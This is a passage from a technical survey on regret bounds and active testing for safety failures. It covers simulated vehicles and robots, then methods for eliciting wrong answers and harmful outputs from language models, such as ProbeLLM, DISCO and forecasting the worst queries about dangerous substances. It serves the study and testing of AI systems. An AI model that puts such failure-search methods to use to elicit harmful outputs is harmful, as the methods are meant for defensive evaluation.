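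When outcomes vary between runs, averages can hide a dangerous pair just as they hide a peak in control. Suppose a pair has a severity of −2 in 99% of runs and 10 in the other 1%. Its mean severity is −1.88, so a tester that minimizes regret in mean severity prefers a pair whose severity is always −0.5, even though that pair never fails. Counting violations fixes this example, but a count gives a rare crash no more weight than a rare breach of a few centimetres. The same problem can arise within a single run if the tester scores it by average distance from an obstacle instead of the closest approach.

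Low regret is also uninformative about the worst case when contexts arrive from outside, as in the earlier example of the dry month.

Ho's results on exploration are less relevant to simulated testing, where the tester can reset the system after every run. With Δ = 2, the best guaranteed peak is 3. A controller that starts with a probing input of 0.5 can guarantee no better than 4, and one that explores first and then fixes its estimate can guarantee no better than 5. The probe disturbs the system the controller has to keep safe, before the controller can use what it learns. This matters more on a test track, where the vehicle from one run may have to be fit for the next.

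## Experiments on simulated vehicles and robots

Experiments on vehicles and robots seldom report regret. They usually count the violations a tester found, record the worst one, or check the tester's labels against known answers. Most test one controller at a time, so the tester chooses only the context, such as a starting position or the behaviour of another car.

### A specification in parts

In the 2018 study by Ghosh and colleagues, the safety requirement is a logical formula, such as "the arm reaches its target or does not rotate unnecessarily". Each condition in the formula has a score that is positive when the condition holds. "And" takes the minimum of two scores and "or" takes the maximum, so the formula becomes a tree with one overall safety score at the top. The tester models each condition's score with a Gaussian process and combines the lower confidence limits through the tree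 to get a lower limit on the overall score.

The tester next runs the environment where the formula's lower limit is lowest. Because severity is the safety score with its sign reversed, this is the GP-UCB rule applied to severity. Suppose the two conditions of an "or" have lower limits of −0.4 and −0.1 in one environment, and −0.2 and −0.3 in another. The formula takes the larger limit in each environment, which is −0.1 in the first and −0.2 in the second, so the tester runs the second even though the first has the lowest single limit.

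If the combined limit is above zero in every environment, the tester declares the controller safe. The verification theorem makes this verdict correct with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that each condition i is a fixed function with a norm of at most Bᵢ, and it uses intervals that extend

ΣBᵢ + 4η√(1 + ln(1/δ) + I)

standard deviations on each side, where η² is the noise variance and I is the information gained so far about all the conditions. Each condition adds its own B to the width, so a long specification takes more tests to verify.

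An appendix bounds the rule's severity regret by √(C₁Tβ_Tγ_(qT)), where the subscript of γ is qT because each test gives q readings, one per condition. The appendix defines regret with the wrong sign, as Baheri and Kochenderfer's theorem does, but the error is harmless here because the rule uses the correct end of the interval, so the standard proof works once the sign is fixed.

The appendix also derives a safety verdict from the regret bound. If the bound on average regret is ε and every test so far has left a margin greater than ε, no violation exists. This method is very slow. For nine unrelated pairs that are all safe by 1 metre, it takes about 8,800 tests even with the narrower intervals of the random-draw theory, while checking the limits directly takes 72.

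The experiments don't measure regret. The simplest is an artificial problem with one factor and a kinked safety score, in which violations fill only 1.6% of the range. With a separate model for each of its two conditions, the search settled on the worst point after about five tests in all 15 repeats. With one model for the combined score, it needed more than 35 tests, and in five repeats it didn't settle on that point within 50. In one such run, the true score lay outside the single model's 95% interval, so a guarantee based on that interval would not have held.

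The other case studies compare active search with random testing on simulated systems, with ten repeats each:

- A car approaches an obstacle at 3 m/s, and its sensor can misplace the obstacle by up to half a metre at each of 100 time steps. In 250 tests, a search over all 100 readings found the most violations and random testing the fewest. The worst overshoot averaged 14 millimetres for the search and 7 for random testing.
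- A two-dimensional robot arm reaches for a target, with six uncertain factors. In 200 tests, separate models consistently found more violations than a single model, and random testing found none in three of the ten repeats.
- An underpowered car builds up momentum to climb a hill, with five uncertain factors and two learned controllers, tested separately. Separate models again found far more violations in 200 tests. For one controller, the single model found fewer than random testing did.

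For that controller, the worst safety scores averaged −0.54 with separate models and −0.39 with a single model. The paper prints −0.044 for random testing and cites these figures as further evidence that random testing beat the single model. That would require an average below −0.39, so −0.044 is probably a misprint for −0.44.

A count of violations is closest to the indicator version of lenient regret. In a continuous space, the tester can raise the count repeatedly by rerunning a violation with slightly different settings. The worst score found is related to simple regret, but the true worst score is known only for the artificial problem.

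### Saving on the accurate simulator

In *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022) let the tester choose between an accurate simulator and a crude one, which is a copy of the accurate simulator with noisy or rounded states. They model the accurate safety score as a multiple of the crude score plus a gap, which has its own Gaussian process. For each environment and simulator, the tester estimates how much a run would reveal about the location of the worst violation. It divides that estimate by a number representing the resources a run uses, 5 for the accurate simulator and 1 for the crude one, and picks the environment and simulator with the highest result.

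They tested one learned controller for each of three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving the underpowered car and landing a spacecraft. Each problem had four to seven uncertain factors. Each search used 25 to 35 tests and was repeated 15 times. The baselines were random search and Bayesian optimization in the accurate simulator alone.

The new method used the accurate simulator 10 to 24% less often. Each replacement run still has a cost of 1, so the total saving is only about 8 to 19%, which hardly fits the paper's description of "much lower cost". For the spacecraft, the method found more violations than standard Bayesian optimization at a similar cost, but its worst violations were milder, with average safety scores of −0.36 and −0.49 using the two crude simulators, compared with −0.55 for the standard method. Which method did better therefore depends on whether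 the aim is to find many violations or the worst one.

These violations don't seem to have been rare. The cart must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its position disturbance ranges from −2 to 2. If this disturbance sets the starting position, half the environments break the requirement before the controller acts. For the spacecraft, the limit is 0.1 and the disturbance reaches 0.5, so the share would be 80%. The counts are again closest to lenient regret, which the study didn't measure. They are also weak evidence of how the method would perform when one context in a thousand fails.

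### Mapping the boundary

Other testers try to label the whole space. *HiddenGems* (Petrov, Fang and colleagues, 2022) uses active learning to find the boundary between safe and unsafe driving scenarios without a full parameter sweep. The method divides the space into a grid and applies level set estimation to the cells. The original grid had 33 × 33 cells for two factors, and the same resolution for five factors would require 39 million.

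Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid the grid with a method called GUARD. They tested a motion planner in ten simulated scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a merge from an on-ramp, each with five continuous factors. A run is a violation if the vehicle comes within 1 metre of another. GUARD runs its first 200 tests where its model is most uncertain and chooses the next 800 by the straddle rule, with σ multiplied by 0.5 instead of the original 1.96. It labels a point safe or unsafe if the model gives that label a probability of at least 70%, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

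To check the labels, the researchers ran each scenario over a fine grid in advance and interpolated between the results. They also replaced the straddle rule with three rules for finding the worst violation. The first is GP-UCB applied to severity. The second picks the test with the largest expected improvement on the worst result so far, and the third picks the test most likely to improve on it.

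| Method, 1,000 tests | Space labelled | Violating region found | Share of "safe" region that violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cells of a coarse grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| HiddenGems, 6 cells per factor | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| GUARD, straddle rule | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |
| GUARD, GP-UCB on severity | 91.5% | 52.4% | 6.0% |
| GUARD, expected improvement | 91.8% | 50.7% | 7.0% |
| GUARD, probability of improvement | 90.7% | 49.0% | 8.2% |

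GUARD did much better than the grid methods, though those methods performed well with only one or two factors, where they could use fine cells. GUARD still missed about 41% of the violating region. Its other scores imply that it labelled roughly 25% of that region safe and left 16% undecided.

Seeking the boundary rather than the worst case made surprisingly little difference. The straddle rule found 6.5 percentage points more of the violating region than GP-UCB, but its result had a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Tu and colleagues suggest that the violating regions are so small that even severe failures lie close to the boundary. The choice mattered far more in the braking example, where the nine pairs were unrelated and repeating the worst one gave no information about the others. In a smooth driving scenario, each severe failure also gives the model information about neighbouring points,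 and a label needs only 70% probability.

These scores are closest to aggregate regret, but they measure shares of the space instead of counting pairs. They are also more useful for safety than aggregate regret because they separate missed violations from false alarms. Tu and colleagues didn't report any form of regret, although they could have estimated all four from their precomputed results.

They also used GUARD to compare two versions of the planner. The more aggressive version failed in 24.0% of the space, compared with 18.5% for the original. Any point where only the more aggressive version fails can serve as a regression test. GUARD mapped each version separately, without using results from one to predict the other. More recent work still includes two-factor methods, such as the one in *Efficient Exploration of Autonomous Driving System Safety Boundaries*, which follows the collision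 boundary with a contour-tracing technique from image processing.

### Failures with different causes

A tester may have only a few dozen runs on real hardware. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024), the tester first simulates the system exhaustively, then uses the hardware runs to look for failures that the simulator missed. It therefore spreads those runs across places its model predicts to be safe, which a tester searching for high severity would avoid.

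The researchers used 20 runs on a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target and 30 on a small racing car. The contexts were the block's starting position for the arm, and the speed and width of the path for the car. They then checked the model's predictions on 20 random runs of each system. For the arm, the reported percentages correspond to 8 of 9 failures predicted correctly, compared with 1 of 9 for a model trained only in simulation. For the car, they correspond to 11 of 11, compared with 4 of 11.

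This score is also close to aggregate regret, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of choosing tests well. The baseline had no hardware data, so random hardware runs might have produced much of the same gain.

Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, address the causes of failures. They argue that existing methods rely on fixed formulas for failure and often overlook the causes and variety of the failures they find. Their tester builds its probability model from the feedback of an expert, either a person or a language model, and prioritizes tests likely to reveal different failures. The method is for systems where each evaluation takes substantial resources.

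The test systems include the block-pushing arm and an object detector in a driving simulator. Parashar and colleagues show one failure of the arm caused by its joint limits and another caused by its training data. For the detector, they show failures caused by bad lighting and by large distance. If severity were the final distance between block and target, the arm's two failures could have the same score, and a tester seeking high severity could keep finding failures from whichever cause left the block furthest from the target. Better demonstrations can fill a gap in the training data but can't change the arm's joint limits. The aim of finding different causes comes closest to discovery regret with causes as the classes.

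### Paired systems

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, August 2026 preprint) combines these ideas with proxy tests that are easier to run. The tester looks for failures of a target system, such as a real robot, and also has results from a proxy, such as a simulator.

For each batch, the tester shortlists scenarios that lie far from those already tested or between clusters of them. It scores each scenario by the mutual information between the scenario's cluster and whether testing it would reveal an unexplored region. The tester then drops scenarios whose predicted severity is below the failure threshold, groups the rest into as many clusters as the batch has tests, and runs the scenario nearest each centre. This method follows *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) in combining a term for learning with one for finding failures,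 but applies them as successive filters instead of adding them.

A failure gets no extra credit for severity above the threshold, so once the tester has run a severe failure, a mild one elsewhere can take priority over another severe one nearby. A rule that simply maximizes severity would choose the nearby severe failure.

The prediction comes from a model trained on target results and corrected with proxy results for similar scenarios. With n paired results and k additional proxy results, the correction multiplies the variance of the local estimate by

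1 − ρ²k/(n + k),

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy results and the model's predictions for the target. A correlation of 0.5 can reduce the variance by up to 25%, but a correlation of 0.15 can reduce it by only about 2%. The formula covers random variation, so it doesn't correct a bias in the model itself.

Three of the four tasks had these settings:

| Target system | What the tester varies | Tests | Repeats |
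|---|---|---|---|
| Driving planner in closed-loop simulation (nuPlan) | Recorded scene, described by 384 numbers | 170 | 4 |
| Simulated arm picking up a can (SIMPLER) | 19 factors, including object and camera positions | 70 | 3 |
| Unitree Go2, a real four-legged robot | Three commanded velocities | 30 | 2 |

The fourth task, KITTI, looks for failures to detect vehicles in real street images, with synthetic copies of the images as the proxy.

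The abstract reports up to twice as many failures as the baselines, but most of the gains in the tables are smaller. On nuPlan, 32% of the new method's tests were failures, compared with 27% for BAMS, a method that combines less and more resource-intensive tests, and 21 to 23% for random choice. On the four-legged robot, 60% of the new method's tests were failures, compared with 50% for BAMS. The new method also found some failures at the highest severity level, where BAMS found none, but this comparison is based on two repeats of 30 tests.

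The nuPlan shares allow a rough estimate of discovery regret. If the shares cover all 170 tests and the pool contains at least 170 failures, an all-knowing tester would find 170 failures. The new method's regret is then about 116, compared with 124 for BAMS and 131 to 134 for random choice. The gain looks modest on this scale because most tests still find no failure.

How many times more failures a method finds than random sampling also depends on how rare failures are. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2025) introduced BAMS, which found ten times as many issues as random sampling on real driving data. No tester could do that on nuPlan, where more than a fifth of random tests fail, so even a perfect tester would find fewer than five times as many failures as random sampling.

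The study also reports average severity, which is as close as any of these experiments comes to measuring severity regret. When two testers face the same problem, the unknown worst severity cancels, so the difference in their average severity gives the difference in their average regret. On nuPlan, a version of the new method without the novelty term had the highest average severity and therefore the lowest severity regret. But it kept sampling the same failures and found fewer overall than the full method.

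A comparison of versions on KITTI shows a different trade-off. The columns for failures give the share of tests above each severity threshold.

| Selection rule | Failures above 0.5 | Failures above 0.7 | Spread of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Predicted severity only | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Novelty only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |

Here the rule that selected tests only for severity found a third more failures above the lower threshold than the full method did, so its lenient regret was lower. However, its failures were much closer together. The full method found more of the severe failures, but the difference between 3% and 1% is weak evidence without a measure of variation between repeats.

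The proxy didn't always help either. Removing it lowered the failure share from 24% to 17% on KITTI but raised it from 32% to 35% on nuPlan. The correlation was about 0.5 on KITTI and only about 0.15 on nuPlan.

Failures can be widely spread but include few distinct faults. Parashar and colleagues describe their measure of spread as the average pairwise distance between failures, but their formula uses squared distances. If half the failures lie at each end of a line of length 1, the average squared distance is 1/2. If they are spread evenly along the line, it is 1/6. The measure therefore scores two faults found repeatedly at opposite ends higher than a full range of different faults. Discovery regret with sensible classes would rank them the other way round.

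The experiment with the four-legged robot also shows how much the results depend on the definition of severity. A test counted as a failure if the robot's average velocity error exceeded 0.7. At high commanded speeds, the robot failed to follow the command because its obstacle avoidance stopped it as it approached the cardboard boxes around the test area, which is hardly a dangerous failure.

### How far the experiments test the theory

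Researchers seldom know the worst severity or the number of violations in a continuous space or on a physical robot, so they usually can't compute severity regret or discovery regret. With a fixed pool of scenarios, they could run every scenario once and then replay different testers on the stored results. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), a study of language agents, does this and includes a policy with access to all the stored results, but the robot studies include no such policy.

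The testers also don't meet all the conditions of the theorems. The standard theorems assume a known kernel, but GUARD refits its kernel every 50 tests. Without refitting, which is closer to the theory, GUARD found 48.6% of the violating region instead of 58.9%. GUARD's selection rule also uses a much smaller multiple of σ than the campaign-wide intervals. Several of the 2026 experiments use neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, so bounds based on γ_T don't directly apply to them.

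The searches described here also used too few tests for good results to confirm or contradict the GP-UCB bound. They ran between 20 and 1,000 tests, and even for nine unrelated pairs the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement on random choice until about 3,200.

The experiments also provide little evidence about growth rates. Tu and colleagues varied the budget most systematically, from 200 to 1,000 tests. Over that range, the growth factor for regret that grows as T^0.69 would be only 36% larger than for regret that grows as √T, and differences between scenarios or random seeds could easily hide that gap.

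Experiments are better at exposing a false assumption. The kinked function in the study by Ghosh and colleagues clearly exposed one, because they knew the true function and could see it leave the model's interval. The same error could go unnoticed on a real robot.

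## Regret and error guarantees in automated testing of language models

When the system under test is a language model, the model is the controller and the prompt or topic is the context. Unlike the speeds and road surfaces in a brake test, the possible prompts can't all be listed in advance, so the tester usually relies on a second language model, the generator, to write new ones as testing proceeds. Adding prompts during testing is a problem for regret theory because the standard bandit theorems assume a fixed set of options.

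### A tree search for wrong answers

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tester that looks for questions a model answers wrongly. Each question has a reference answer, which the generator can check by running Python code or searching the web. Another language model judges whether the tested model's answer matches the reference. A mismatch is a failure, which counts here as a violation.

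ProbeLLM keeps its questions in two trees, both starting from benchmark questions that the model got wrong. In the Macro tree, the generator takes questions that represent the topics covered so far and writes one on a different topic. In the Micro tree, it makes a small change to an existing question, such as swapping a name.

For each test, ProbeLLM first chooses a tree and then moves down it until it reaches a question with room for another variant. At every step it takes the branch with the highest

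p̂ + β√(ln N/n),

where p̂ is the share of failures in the n tests already run through that branch, N is the number of tests run through its parent, and β sets how much to explore. With β = 1 and N = 20, a branch with five failures in eight tests scores 1.24, and a branch with one failure in two tests scores 1.72, so ProbeLLM takes the second. The generator writes a new question there, and the result updates the counts along the whole path.

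### The regret bound and its assumptions

An appendix to the paper defines regret as

R_T = Tμ* − Σₜ E[μ(iₜ)],

where μ(iₜ) is the failure rate of the topic area chosen for test t, and μ* is the highest failure rate in the entire search space. This is cumulative regret with each failure worth 1. For a single branching point, Huang and colleagues use the standard UCB result. After n tests, an area whose failure rate is Δ below the best has had at most 8 ln n/Δ² + 4.3 tests on average. They extend this to a tree of depth D and conclude that regret grows no faster than ln T times a polynomial in D, so average regret tends to zero.

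Each search in the experiments had only 100 tests, and with n = 100, the limit on tests of an inferior area is below 100 only if Δ is greater than 0.62. The result would therefore allow ProbeLLM to run all its tests in an area with a failure rate of 30% when another area had a rate of 90%.

The proof also has more serious problems, starting with the assumption that each area has a fixed failure rate. The Macro generator has instructions to move away from topics it has already covered, so its later questions come from a different distribution than its early ones. Suppose a branch yields 12 failures in its first 20 tests, and then the generator moves on to easier topics with a failure rate of 20%. After 20 more tests, p̂ is about 40%, twice the current rate. A branch's p̂ also depends on which of its sub-branches ProbeLLM has visited most, and that changes during the search.

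The definition of μ* includes areas that the generator has never written about. If the model fails at most half the time in every area in the tree but 90% of the time in an undiscovered one, each test adds at least 0.4 to regret. Average regret then can't tend to zero unless the generator eventually finds that area, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

The limit is hard to interpret because every test adds a new question to the tree. If each question can have three variants and the tree extends four levels below a starting question, it has room for 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 tests. A search in a tree of fixed depth and width must therefore end, and if the depth grows instead, D is no longer a constant in the bound.

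Huang and colleagues acknowledge that tree search can have very high regret in the worst case. They argue that the Micro stage and answer checking prevent this by making the estimated failure rates more stable. But tree search can also do badly when a region full of failures can be reached only through questions that the model answers correctly, and more accurate checking doesn't help there. The theorem gives some reason to expect UCB to work well on a fixed list of topics, but it isn't a guarantee for ProbeLLM.

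### The objective and the regret count different things

The paper's stated aim is to find failure modes, recurring patterns with a common cause. If n_k is the number of failures found in mode k, the suggested utility is

U = Σₖ min(n_k, m).

The cap m limits the credit for each mode, so with m = 5, a sixth failure in the same mode adds no credit. The regret in the appendix has no such cap.

Suppose three topic areas have failure rates of 80%, 40% and 20%, and each contains one failure mode. The table compares two ways of allocating 100 tests, with m = 5.

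| | Expected failures | Regret | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests in the 80% area | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| Tests divided evenly | 47 | 33 | 14.7 |

The tester with zero regret gets only a third of the maximum utility of 15. This is another case of the repeat problem, so a proof of low regret is not evidence that ProbeLLM meets its own objective. The instruction to move on to new topics contributes more to that objective, although it also breaks the assumption of fixed rates.

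### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models released in 2024 and 2025, starting from five benchmarks covering academic knowledge, language understanding, Python programming, common sense and truthfulness. They ran 100 tests per model for each benchmark. The share of generated questions a model got wrong ranged from 31% (GPT-oss-20b on language understanding) to 90% (Llama-3.1-8b on programming). The average across benchmarks was 37% for GPT-oss-20b and 80% for Llama-3.1-8b.

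These error rates give an upper bound on regret. Since μ* can't exceed 1, average regret is at most 63% for GPT-oss-20b and 20% for Llama-3.1-8b. The same tester has a smaller upper bound on Llama-3.1-8b, the weaker model, simply because failures are easier to find there.

Llama-3.1-8b had error rates of 71 to 90% with ProbeLLM, compared with 38 to 67% with AutoDetect, an earlier weakness-finding method. Searching deeper in the tree raised the error rate on four of the five benchmarks. The balance between the two trees was not consistently related to the error rate. None of these comparisons replaces the UCB rule with random choice, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the rule that the theorem describes.

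The failure rate depends on the generator as well as the model being tested. Gemini-2.5-flash got 31% of questions wrong when Claude-4.5-sonnet wrote them and 56% wrong when Llama-3.3-70b wrote them.

Some recorded failures may also be errors in the test. Human annotators judged about 94% of the sampled reference answers correct. If the other 6% all produced false failures, they would account for about a sixth of the failures recorded for a model with a 37% error rate. A search that favours branches with many recorded failures may concentrate on topics where the generator writes bad reference answers.

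### From failing examples to a pattern

ProbeLLM groups failures into failure modes by the content of the question and the kind of error. A language model then describes each group, using typical members and comparing borderline ones with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8b had 19 groups averaging 12.6 failures each, while an existing-benchmark baseline gave four groups averaging 60. Across the five models with reported figures, between 32% and 50% of failures fitted no group. When annotators saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time.

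The groups are therefore coherent, but the model may not be especially weak on the topics they describe. DeepSeek-v3.2 got about 42% of all generated questions wrong, and its groups averaged 11 failures each. If ProbeLLM had generated 26 questions of the kind a group describes, 11 failures would be about the usual rate. A group contains only failures, so calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the similar questions that the model answered correctly.

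The paper also has a theorem about confirming a failure mode. If every variant near a known failure fails with probability at least p, then n independent variants include another failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and n = 20, this bound is about 88%. But a model that failed on a random 10% of all questions, with no pattern, would produce a second failure just as often.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a pattern as a statistical hypothesis instead. In one example, the null hypothesis is that the model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time, and rejecting it counts as a discovery. A single summary over 100 words is an example of the behaviour but very weak evidence against the null hypothesis.

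A tester that examines many hypotheses will find some false patterns by chance. If it reports ten behaviours and three aren't real, its false discovery proportion is 0.3. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over repeated campaigns, with an empty report counted as zero. Unlike aggregate regret, it doesn't count missed violations, so a tester can get a perfect rate of zero by reporting nothing.

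Madras and colleagues measured the false discovery rate of five methods in which a language model decides what to report without a statistical test. The simplest method is to ask the target model to describe its own behaviour. The most adaptive uses an "investigator agent" that logs every answer and uses the log to choose the next prompts. The researchers checked each reported behaviour with 100 new queries. Averaged across tasks, the methods' false discovery rates ranged from 0.4 to 0.95, although the investigator agent averaged 0.27 on the text tasks alone.

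### Evidence that can accumulate

Adaptive testing makes ordinary p-values awkward, because a tester that keeps collecting data until p falls below 5% will reject a true null hypothesis far too often. Madras and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against it. One way to compute it from a p-value is

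e = 0.5/√p.

In the summary example, suppose 12 of the first 30 summaries exceed 100 words. If the true rate were 20%, the probability p of 12 or more would be 0.0095, so e = 0.5/√0.0095 = 5.1. In a second batch, 11 of 30 are too long, which gives p = 0.026 and e = 3.1. The tester multiplies the e-values from separate batches, which gives 16. If a third batch has only six long summaries, its e-value is 0.66 and the product drops to 10.6.

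The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and plays a game that is fair or unfavourable when the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the gambler's expected final amount is at most 1 dollar, whatever the rule for stopping. The tester may therefore look at the results before deciding whether to run another batch.

The eBH procedure turns e-values for K hypotheses into a list of discoveries. To keep the false discovery rate at or below α, it reports the k hypotheses with the highest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all of them have

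e ≥ K/(αk).

Each false discovery adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion, and by this condition 1/k is at most αe/K. There are at most K true null hypotheses, and the e-value for each averages at most 1, so the false discovery proportion averages at most α.

Madras and colleagues added eBH to the five methods, using half the budget to find hypotheses and half to test them with new queries. False discovery rates fell to around the 10% target, except on some image tasks, but the methods lost 36% of their true discoveries on average.

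### DISCO

Part of the loss may occur because eBH needs K in advance. A tester with 900 queries and batches of 30 could test up to 30 hypotheses, so it must set K = 30. Suppose it tests only 12, and the three highest e-values are 60, 45 and 42. With α = 0.1 and K = 30, reporting three hypotheses requires e-values of at least 100, so the tester reports none. With K = 12, the requirement would be 40, and it could report all three.

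The tester can't simply set K to the number it happened to test. If it stopped proposing hypotheses whenever it got a lucky high e-value, K would be small exactly when false evidence was strong, and the proof of eBH would fail. DISCO, the new method, gets round this by limiting what the tester knows while it chooses hypotheses. It works as follows:

1. Choose a new hypothesis or return to an earlier one.
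2. Run a batch of new queries, compute an e-value and multiply it into the hypothesis's total.
3. Stop testing the hypothesis if its total reaches a fixed ceiling or it has had a fixed number of batches. In the experiments, these limits were 50 and three.
4. When the budget runs out, apply eBH with K equal to the number of hypotheses actually tested and an adjusted α.

When choosing the next hypothesis, the tester sees only which broad range each total falls in, not the exact total or the model's answers. Given the range, the exact e-value of a true null hypothesis gives no further information about K, so most of the eBH proof still holds.

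The theorem also assumes that each answer depends only on its own query, which would be false if the model remembered earlier queries, and that the distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis is known. The second assumption is a problem for hypotheses of the form "at most 20%", because a true rate of 5% gives a different distribution from a true rate of 20%. A fallback bound in the appendix avoids this assumption, but with K limited to 30 and a ceiling of 50 it is α + 0.6, which is too weak to be useful. The bound is probably very pessimistic, since a true rate below 20% makes high e-values less likely.

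Under all the assumptions, the false discovery rate is at most

αE_A + K̄P_H,

where K̄ is the largest possible number of hypotheses. E_A is the highest average e-value of a true null hypothesis that stays below the ceiling, and P_H is the probability that one reaches it. With α = 0.05, K̄ = 30, a ceiling of 200 and e-values computed as above, the bound is 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006 = 0.052.

The experiments used a version that DISCO computes after the run. It keeps the false discovery rate at or below 10%, provided that no true null hypothesis reached the ceiling. That condition was guaranteed to hold with a probability that averaged about 96% for text and 98% for images. Without the condition, the same proof gives upper limits on the false discovery rate of about 14% for text and 12% for images.

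### How much DISCO gained

The text tasks were to find conditions in which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or answers without hedging words. The image tasks concerned the colours of cats, the handedness of people and symmetrical patterns. The table gives averages per run, and each true discovery was confirmed with 100 new queries. The fixed-K method also tests hypotheses adaptively, but sets K to the largest possible number.

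| Method | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images | False discovery rate, text | False discovery rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive testing, eBH with fixed K | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive testing, report if e > 10 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

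DISCO made 62% more true discoveries than the fixed-K method on text and 68% more on images. The gain varied by task, and on symmetrical patterns both methods found only about one behaviour per run.

Reporting every hypothesis with an e-value above 10 did slightly better than DISCO on text, but this rule doesn't guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate. Each true null hypothesis has up to a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. If only 5 of 100 hypotheses describe real behaviours, the rule could produce 9.5 false discoveries on average, more than the number of real behaviours. In a synthetic experiment with sparse behaviours, DISCO kept the false discovery rate below the target and the rule did not. Safety failures in a mature model are likely to be sparse too, so the guarantee matters more for finding them than these language and image tasks suggest.

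Testing for rare failures also takes more data. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs at least about 150 queries per hypothesis on average. DISCO's experiments allowed 60 to 150 queries per hypothesis, which is enough to test for a common behavior but probably too few to test for a rare violation.

Madras and colleagues give no regret bound for DISCO, but it suits discovery regret better than ordinary UCB because it stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong and uses the remaining queries to test others. DISCO's guarantee covers only the behaviours it reports and can't show how many others remain undiscovered.

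### Looking for the single worst query

Sometimes one very dangerous prompt matters more than any pattern. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces a specified harmful output. It uses a sample of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. This objective is closest to simple regret, since only the worst query counts.

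The forecast relies on a pattern among the most dangerous queries. If one query in n has an elicitation probability above p, then −log p tends to fall as a power of n. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3 for each tenfold increase in n. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 1.78, so the forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is 1.7%. In practice, the method fits this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

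Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries about dangerous substances would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a distribution to the whole sample, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

They report that such forecasts can also help divide a fixed compute budget between generators. Suppose a second generator's worst query in 1,000 has a probability of 0.025%, higher than the first generator's 0.01%, but its −log p falls by only 10% for each tenfold increase in queries. At 100,000 queries, its forecast is 0.12%, compared with 1.7% for the first generator. A tester who relied only on the results from the first 1,000 queries would choose the second generator, although the first is more likely to produce the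 worst query in the larger run. These forecasts assume that queries are drawn independently from the same distribution, so they don't apply directly to a generator that changes its queries in response to earlier results.
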